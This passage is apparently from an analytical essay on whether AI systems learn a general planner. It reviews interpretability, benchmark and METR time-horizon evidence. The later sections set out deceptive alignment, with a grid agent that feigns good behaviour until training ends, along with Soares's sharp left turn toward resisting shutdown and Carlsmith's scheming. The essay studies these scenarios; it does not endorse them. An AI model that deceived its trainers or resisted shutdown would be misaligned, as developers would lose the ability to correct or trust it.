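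When writing couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. So a model can represent a rhyme early without choosing the words before it to fit. A study that counts the early rhyme as a plan will find more planning than one that also checks whether the rhyme influenced the words in between.

Evidence from longer tasks also points to short horizons. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models that reason in writing before answering and described their planning as "myopic". The models' activations mostly support the next step of the reasoning rather than a route to the end, although on simple problems they may contain a rough idea of the whole from early on. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text, and found that the horizon depends on the task. The models also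 kept information about correct continuations that they didn't use. This resembles Leela's alternative lines, but a model could keep such information simply because several next words are likely, without comparing where they lead.

These findings count against the idea that when a language model reasons in writing, it has already worked out a long plan silently and is merely writing it down. The model can still plan more than a few words ahead, because it can keep a longer plan in its text.

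### A workspace that many tasks share

Chess, Sokoban and rhyming each involve a narrow skill, but a simple core would have to serve many skills. The most relevant evidence is the main result of Gurnee and colleagues. They took their idea from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately but share a small workspace, and that anything in it becomes available to all of them. The researchers looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

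The method finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. It averages over a thousand texts, so that each pattern reflects a general tendency to use the word and not the word's role in one sentence. Typically about 25 of the patterns are noticeably active at once, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The rest carries other information, much of it about grammar and bookkeeping.

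This small part has a large effect on reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the word "spider" is active inside the model although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed to 6. Over 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time. They usually took effect in earlier layers than replacements of the answer itself, which suggests that the model works out the animal first.

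In the experiment most relevant to a shared mechanism, researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way in different sentences, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. They tested 192 combinations of a replacement and a question, covering countries, months, animals and numbers. The replacement worked in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the method doesn't capture how the model represents numbers. So different operations often use the same representation, but the evidence is uneven.

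Much of what the model does bypasses the workspace. With a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace changed the model's example of a famous author in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active patterns at every position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, which supports the idea that writing can replace internal memory.

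The study supports a shared format for information more than a shared planner. Separate circuits might find a capital city, choose a rhyme and combine two facts, using the workspace to pass results to one another. Minsky's society of simple processes could also share results this way. Suppressing the workspace also damaged translation and summarising, so its role isn't specific to planning. The brain's multiple-demand network isn't specific to planning either, and might only hold instructions in memory. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that language models have the full architecture described by global workspace theory, and their method covers only concepts that match a single token.

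Still, the result makes a general planner somewhat more plausible. A planner for many domains would need a common way to represent goals and intermediate results, and these models seem to have one.

### The findings side by side

The table gives answers to three questions about each line of work. "Not shown" means the evidence described above doesn't establish an answer.

| Study | Network and task | Look-ahead? | Retargetable? | More than one domain? |
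|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues; Cruz; Sandmann and colleagues | Leela, chess | Yes, clearly to the third move and faintly to the seventh | Not shown; steering made it less cautious but didn't change its aim | No |
| Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues | Recurrent network, Sokoban | Yes, over long routes | Partly, to new positions of the marked squares | No |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 open models, rhymes and questions | Yes | Not shown | Two kinds of task; a shared planner not shown |
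| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B, rhymes | No, it improvises | No plan to retarget | Not shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, word choice and rhymes | Yes in larger models, but seldom far | Partly, toward chosen words | Several kinds of text; a shared planner not shown |
| *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* | Language models, written reasoning | Mostly to the next step | Not shown | Not shown |
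| *Internal Planning in Language Models* | Language models, grammars, paths and text | Depends on the task | Not shown | Several tasks; a shared planner not shown |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude models, rhymes and many other tasks | Yes, in rhymes | Partly, to another rhyme | Yes for the shared format; a shared planner not shown |

The answers get weaker from the first column to the third. Training can evidently produce look-ahead, so the claim that networks learn only fixed reactions is wrong. But each planner that researchers have examined closely either works in only one game or plans only a short way ahead in a text.

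### What would count as a general planner

The most convincing evidence for a general planner would be one set of components that plans in several unrelated domains. Suppose researchers disabled the parts of a language model that choose subgoals when it repairs a program, and found that the model could no longer plan a train journey or organise an essay either, though its knowledge of code, timetables and the essay's subject was intact. The three tasks would then very probably share a planner. If the same parts also handled new domains without growing much, the planner would be compact as well as general.

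Researchers could also replace only the representation of the goal, using a goal that the model had never pursued in that setting. If the model has a general planner, everything it does next should change to serve the new goal, including pursuing subgoals that the old one didn't require. Replacing "fight" with "light" is a very small version of this test. It changed two words at the end of a line, and both rhymes were of a kind that must have appeared many times in the model's training data.

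The strongest evidence against a general planner would be finding that a highly capable model plans with a different mechanism in each of many domains, and that disabling one leaves the others working. It would also count against a general planner if the model could plan for new goals only when they closely resembled goals from training. Cruz's specialised heads hint at separate mechanisms within a single game, but a general planner could also have some specialised parts.

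Simply failing to find a planner would be much weaker evidence, because the planner might use concepts that no probe was designed to detect. If the planner operated mainly through written reasoning, researchers would have to change a subgoal in the text and see whether the later steps changed to match.

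## Do agentic abilities rise and transfer together?

Few people outside the AI companies can look inside the most capable models, but anyone can compare how well they perform. If one planner served many domains, improving it should raise a model's scores in all of them, whereas developers would have to improve separate mechanisms for each domain one at a time.

### One number for many benchmarks

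A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI relates a model's index to its score on each benchmark with an S-shaped curve:

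expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If s is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 165, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on the first and 18% on the second. A model with a capability of 160 should score 73% and 38%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that these predictions match the real scores very well, though they could easily have been wrong. It also describes a second analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the others.

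Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was nearly as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as for pairs from the same category.

Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, children with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both. In the same way, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch AI accepts that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. The index's scale is also partly a matter of convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as they do for IQ, so equal gains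 in points need not be equal gains in ability.

The variation left after removing the general factor is mostly noise. A possible exception is a second, weaker factor that separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The factor is only borderline significant, but it suggests that a developer can improve agentic abilities somewhat separately from other abilities.

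Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. One could tell the worlds apart by giving models an unusual test and checking whether the general factor still predicts their scores. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

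### How abilities can correlate without a common mechanism

Psychologists have argued for over a century about the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests, which they summarise with a single factor, g. The obvious explanation is that g measures something real in the brain, but in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the pattern could arise without it if separate abilities help each other grow.

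They called this mutualism. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that they borrowed their equations from ecology, where species can help each other to grow:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i x_i Σ_j M_ij x_j / K_i

Here x_i is the present level of ability i, a_i is its growth rate, and K_i is the level it would reach alone. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when

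x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

Suppose that four children have only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and that each ability adds half of its level to the other. We choose limits that are completely uncorrelated:

| Child | Vocabulary limit alone | Reasoning limit alone | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Ben | 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Cara | 12 | 6 | 20 | 16 |
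| Dan | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The final levels correlate at 0.8. A psychologist who tested these children would find a strong general factor, but nothing inside the children corresponds to it. The effects needn't be this strong or run in both directions. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that some abilities may affect others only indirectly.

Some evidence suggests that people develop in this way. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism explained these gains better than a model with a single general factor. *Mutualistic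 Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies cover just two abilities, so they don't show that mutualism explains the whole of g.

Abilities might also help each other in language models, even if the models don't develop like children. Practice at writing programs might help a model reason in steps, and better reasoning might help it write programs. A general factor could therefore come from a common mechanism, from abilities that help each other, or from developers who improve many abilities at once. A common mechanism could be a better understanding of language, rather than a planner, since that would help with nearly every benchmark.

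### The length of task that models can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses time horizons to measure whether a model can pursue a goal through many steps, which benchmarks of short questions don't test. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

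METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a typical β of about 0.6, a model with an eight-hour horizon should complete 86% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. It should complete 80% of tasks that are about an hour and a half long.

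Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This was due to a shortage of hard tasks, so the warning isn't evidence that progress had stopped.

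METR has since added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

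These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the prediction that agents would lose track of what they were doing on long tasks. Ngo expected each tenfold increase in task length to be about as hard as the last, but METR has found that the increases are coming faster. METR (2026) put the doubling time at seven months from 2019 to 2025, which makes a tenfold increase take about 23 months. At the faster rate of 3.6 months per doubling, it takes about 12 months.

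A long time horizon doesn't show that a model can keep to a purpose for a long time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a week may take an agent much less. But METR doesn't count a task as long just because it contains many separate pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems, can count as a long task.

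Length is also only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were mainly random lapses, we would expect more mixed results. The pattern suggests it lacked something specific that the tasks it always failed required.

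### Different horizons in different domains

If one ability governed all these tasks, a model might be expected to have similar horizons everywhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using data up to early 2025:

| Domain | 50% time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
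| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

The growth rates are similar for the first two groups, as one would expect if something common to both were improving. But the horizons differ enormously. One possible reason is that the models planned well but carried out their plans badly. On one computer-use benchmark, the developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that can't click the right button will fail even with a good plan, so a short horizon doesn't necessarily indicate poor planning. METR doubts that inaccurate clicks explain the poor results on another benchmark, which lets models read the structure of web pages directly.

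The horizons are also rough estimates. Many of the benchmarks had no timings from people, and METR sometimes had to assume a value for β. Video questions didn't fit the method, because models did nearly as well on long videos as on short ones. Presumably, a question about an hour-long film doesn't need sixty times as many steps as a question about a one-minute clip.

Critics have more basic objections to METR's method. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed too few people, that those people weren't representative, and that the tasks are unrealistic. For instance, a program scores every task automatically, and none of the tasks in METR's original study involved other agents. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that success half the time is a low standard, and suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools and scaffolds. METR concedes that its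 tasks are cleaner than most real work. These objections matter a lot for predictions about jobs, but less for whether agents fail at longer tasks, since the tasks were equally artificial when models could only do short ones.

Open-ended work still seems to be harder for models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. So models are strongest where they have had the most training, as the contingent view predicts. But a general planner might also do badly on open-ended work,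 because it can't search for a good research idea if it can't recognise one.

### Tasks inside an AI company

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these results for 2026:

| Length of task for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
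| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. The kind of work made a much bigger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. Differences in task length may explain some of this gap, but if each doubling lowers success by 11 points here too, the lengths would have to differ by a factor of more than thirty to explain all of it.

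Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark put these 80% horizons 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert on the project may be up to ten times as fast. The rest suggests that an agent's abilities transfer only partly from tidy tasks to messy ones.

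METR's work on cost also shows agents falling behind people as problems get bigger. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made much faster. People needed about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. The two best models improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and at budgets above about $3,300, people were better value than any of the models. Much of the human effort had gone into ideas that failed, so a long project requires knowing when to give up on an approach as well as remembering the goal.

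### Unfamiliar games

The most direct test of transfer is to put a model in a situation it hasn't practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, with fewer being better.

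When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, a scaffold that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. This was apparently still the highest verified score on that scaffold in late November.

A fixed set of habits for familiar tasks can't easily explain such a rapid rise, but practice might, if developers trained their models on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became easier to overfit as developers trained on data aimed at those versions. A model that has practised learning unfamiliar games might have learned to plan only in games, which wouldn't help it run a hospital. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize also points out that the games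 are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

With a different scaffold, which relies on OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% and took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, on average. This change in the program around the model took it from solving much of the benchmark to solving nearly all of it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) helps to explain why. The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and had the scaffold condense the history once it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

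Both changes only preserve the model's own work, without adding information about how to plan or the rules of a game. This suggests that the model does much of its planning in its written reasoning, over many passes through the network, and plans badly when it loses part of that reasoning. A person who could keep only a few notes between moves would also play worse, even if their ability to plan were unchanged.

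The scaffold also matters in everyday tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports on ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded on 56% of attempts with one scaffold and 38.1% with another. The choice of model generally mattered more, which is evidence that most of the planning doesn't come from the scaffold. But the scaffold made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones, perhaps because stronger models produced more useful work that a poor scaffold could lose.

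### Do preferences become more consistent?

The coherence theorems give some reason to expect capable agents to act as though they had one scale of value. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models do. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. The preferences of the more capable models fit such a function better.

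The fit allows for some randomness, because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose a model chooses outcome A over B 84% of the time, and B over C equally often. A common statistical method for noisy choices, with equal noise for each outcome, would place A one unit above B and B one unit above C. A is then two units above C, so the model should choose A over C about 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the three outcomes don't fit on one scale.

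Critics doubt that such choices reveal stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the cultural preferences of leading models varied greatly with how a question was presented. Forcing a model to choose between two options can also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. If a small change of wording reverses a model's answers, a utility function fitted to one wording may reflect the wording more than the model's preferences.

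Both findings may be correct. A model could answer very consistently in one question format and give different but equally consistent answers in another. That would be evidence against a single fixed scale of value. Shard theory predicts roughly this pattern, but it isn't the only explanation. In either case, answers about hypothetical outcomes don't show what a model would pursue during a long task.

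### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency in what models do, using the same task many times. If an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal, its errors should be similar on each attempt. If it is a "hot mess", they should vary. The study divides a model's error into these two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average result, and variance is how much individual results differ from that average. The study calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose that three controllers should each set a room to 20 degrees, and that each makes four attempts:

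| Settings | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 20, 26, 20, 26 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

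Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of errors stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. Their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to pursue it reliably, which is close to what Ngo expected of an agent working over a long period.

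Some of this randomness is easy to reduce. Averaging the answers from several attempts cut variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email, but it can notice a mistake and correct it. Letting models reason for longer also made most of them slightly less incoherent, perhaps because they used the time to check their work.

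The random share of a model's error can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though both kinds of error shrink. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched them well. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

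Random errors don't show that a system lacks a planner or a goal, either. Someone who wants to get to the station but doesn't know the way may guess a different road each day. Their goal and method of planning stay the same, and only their beliefs are uncertain. To distinguish this person from someone with no settled destination, we would have to see what each does after a wrong turn. The person with a destination should turn back on discovering the mistake, so their routes will vary much more than where they end up.

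## Risk arguments that need a learned general planner

Deceptive alignment, the sharp left turn and scheming are three influential arguments about AI risk. All three assume that training will give AI systems a goal that nobody intended and a way of working out how to achieve it.

### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues begin with the possibility that a learned optimiser's objective differs from the score used to train it. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors are red. A network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things will get the same score. If someone paints the doors blue and adds red boxes, the network that looks for red things will go efficiently to the boxes. Getting the learned objective to match the training score is called the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a score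 that captures what people want.

Testing the system on a few blue doors would expose this fault. Deceptive alignment is harder to expose because the system has worked out that training will change it if it scores badly. It therefore does whatever scores well, so that it can pursue its own objective later.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent on a small grid that plays five rounds, two during training and three afterwards. The training score rewards it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to visit corner B in as many of the five rounds as possible. If it goes to B during training, training replaces its objective, and it goes to A from then on.

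| Agent's plan | Corners visited | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B, A, A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A, A, B, B, B | 3 |

An agent that cared only about the current round would go to B immediately and reveal its objective. So the argument needs an objective that extends beyond the changes training makes. The agent must also know that training is selecting it, and roughly what for, and it must expect the threat of change to end. This table sets out these conditions and the other premises, and marks where general planning comes in:

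| Premise | Does it need a general planner? |
|---|---|
| The system searches for actions that serve an objective it represents | It needs a planner, but a narrow one would do |
| The objective differs from the training score | No |
| The objective extends beyond the changes training makes | No, but it needs a lasting goal |
| The system knows about its training and expects the threat of change to end | No, a good enough world model would do |
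| It works out that good behaviour now will serve its objective later | Yes, because the plan has to cover its own training and its developers |
| It pursues its objective effectively in new situations | Yes, if those situations are varied enough |

A learned optimiser that could search only through chess moves couldn't plan to deceive its developers, because the developers would not be represented in its search. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world.

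They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Leela's play is some reason to doubt the assumption, since it sometimes finds the winning move by looking ahead and then plays a safer one. A system like that might work out a deceptive plan but not carry it out.

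The pressures that affect whether training produces a planner also affect whether the planner becomes deceptive. A deceptive system has to use computation to watch for a chance to pursue its own objective, so a penalty on running time discourages deception. But a deceptive system may have a shorter description than an honest one. It can infer from its surroundings what the training score rewards, whereas a system that has made the score its own objective may have to store it in full. Hubinger and colleagues don't know how large either effect is. They accept that inner alignment isn't a concern if advanced systems are very unlikely to contain learned optimisers.

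### The sharp left turn

A system might also behave well in training without deception, then behave badly when it becomes more capable. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that some AI will eventually generalise far beyond its training and master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He doesn't expect it to need training in its most impressive feats. He calls this change a "sharp left turn", and expects that the system's good behaviour won't generalise along with its abilities.

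Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that staff describe in English. They avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, give good answers to moral questions, and let certain characters remove them from a game. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities improve rapidly. It had been trained to accept shutdown and not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, but only the latter training still works in new settings.

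He attributes the difference to what training on different tasks has in common. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and he believes that a simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every way of sharing out apples. He thinks systems tend to converge on this structure, but it leaves open what a system optimises for, and nothing similar pulls the system's goals toward what the developers want. A system that has learned the structure can also see that being shut down would interfere with almost any project, so its planning works against its training to accept shutdown.

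This argument uses the simple core to explain both why abilities in very different fields should improve together and why the goal is free to vary. Soares's structure leaves the goal open, so it is a planner that can be given a new goal, just as the path-search program can be given a new marked square. If a system's abilities were instead many separate skills, each shaped by its own training, the restraints built into those skills might last as long as the skills did.

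Soares relies heavily on human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured apes that ate and mated in ways that spread their genes. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand this, they didn't make spreading their genes a goal, and they invented condoms. Critics answer that developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect a system, test it and change its training when they foresee a problem. Biological fitness is also a poor example of a fixed target, because it depends on rivals and surroundings that keep changing. These replies weaken the analogy, but people's indifference to genetic fitness still shows that a capable mind can understand what it was selected for and want something else.

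Some defenders argue from description length instead of evolution. They say ideal agency has a short description, so many different systems can approximate it, while human values take a long description and are easy to miss. This argument supports the difference between abilities and goals but, as with the argument from AIXI, we can learn little from it about practical agents, including whether their abilities would improve suddenly.

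Another objection is that thinking accurately and pursuing goals coherently might have the same underlying structure and still emerge at very different times. Matter and energy are equivalent, but making one kilogram of matter takes at least 25 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would have been a mistake to predict before the industrial revolution that people who harnessed more energy would soon manufacture matter in bulk. Similarly, an AI might become a superb scientist long before its goals were coherent enough to make it resist shutdown.

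The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he concedes that people who are sceptical now may remain so until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could certain new abilities if they arrived without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those abilities beforehand. Since he wrote, the length of the tasks that agents can finish has grown from minutes to days over many releases. This is only weak evidence against a sudden jump, because he expects the jump at a level of generality that these systems may not have reached.

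### The same argument without a single core

A sharp left turn may not need a single mechanism. AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines it as a scenario where an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains but the alignment properties that held earlier don't. In 2022 Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues restated the argument as three claims: capabilities generalise to many domains, earlier alignment techniques fail during the transition, and people can't intervene in time. Their version doesn't require the capabilities to generalise all at once or in a sudden jump.

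On this version of the argument, twenty separate mechanisms would be enough if together they took a system into situations its alignment training didn't cover. For example, an agent could save useful facts, strategies and programs to a database and read them before each new task. It might become much more capable than the system its developers tested, even though its weights never changed.

The weaker version is easier to believe, but it gives less reason to expect a disaster. Soares used the core to explain why abilities would generalise and good behaviour wouldn't. Without the core, the argument needs a separate explanation of why alignment techniques would fail. Gradual change would also give developers more chances to notice and correct failures.

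Some people argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason is that judging conduct is often easier than performing the task. A patient who can't make a diagnosis can still understand that a doctor shouldn't lie about one. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of autonomy and supervision. People can keep correcting a system's behaviour if they check its work as its abilities grow, but if it learns and acts by itself for months, its abilities may outgrow the corrections it received. Byrnes tries to reconcile the two cases but is still mostly pessimistic.

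### Scheming, with clean or messy goals

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a more detailed version of the worry about deception. It defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later, for the system itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat more capable than a person, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained in the ordinary way on long and varied tasks. Since this estimate assumes that the system pursues goals coherently, someone who thought ordinary training had a 40% chance of producing such a system would get a 10% chance of scheming by this route.

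His basic argument is that many different goals could lead a system to scheme. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a system could do well because it wants to make paperclips, satisfy its curiosity or achieve almost anything else that power would help with. The goals that would lead it to do well without scheming are much more specific. So training could easily produce a schemer's goal, either by chance or because giving the system such a goal is an easy way to improve its performance.

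The strength of this argument depends partly on whether a system's goals are separate from its capabilities. Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if they are, so that one could change the goal and leave the rest alone. He calls it "messy" if the goals are a "tangled kludge of local heuristics", impulses and patterns of attention. For example, a woman who takes care of her health may enjoy running, dislike the smell of cigarettes and buy fruit out of habit. She pursues health quite effectively, but nobody could make her pursue wealth instead by changing one thing in her brain.

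Messy goals weaken the most common explanation of why a system would scheme, which is that it wants to prevent training from changing its goals. Training keeps adjusting the whole network to improve performance, even when the system already performs well. If the same machinery serves both goals and capabilities, an adjustment that improves a capability may also change a goal. Behaving well during training then doesn't protect the system's goals, so the system has less reason to scheme.

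Even clean goals might change. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a deceptive system's objective would "crystallise", because it no longer affects what the system does in training and so training would do little to alter it. But Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that, for the same reason, training would do nothing to keep the objective fixed, so it could drift from one schemer's goal to another. A system that foresaw this drift would have less to gain from waiting, unless it expected to value whatever its successors wanted.

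An honest system with messy goals would also be harder to turn into a schemer through training, which works by small improvements. A small change to how the goal is represented might be enough in a clean system, but in a messy one many heuristics might have to change together, and changing only a few might not help.

Some of Carlsmith's other arguments compare the number or the simplicity of the goals that training could produce. These also become less clear if a system has no distinct goal to count or measure. Carlsmith doesn't give the simplicity argument much weight. He points out that schemers and honest systems both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, so a schemer can be simpler only in specifying which concept motivates it. He guesses that this advantage is substantially smaller than the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

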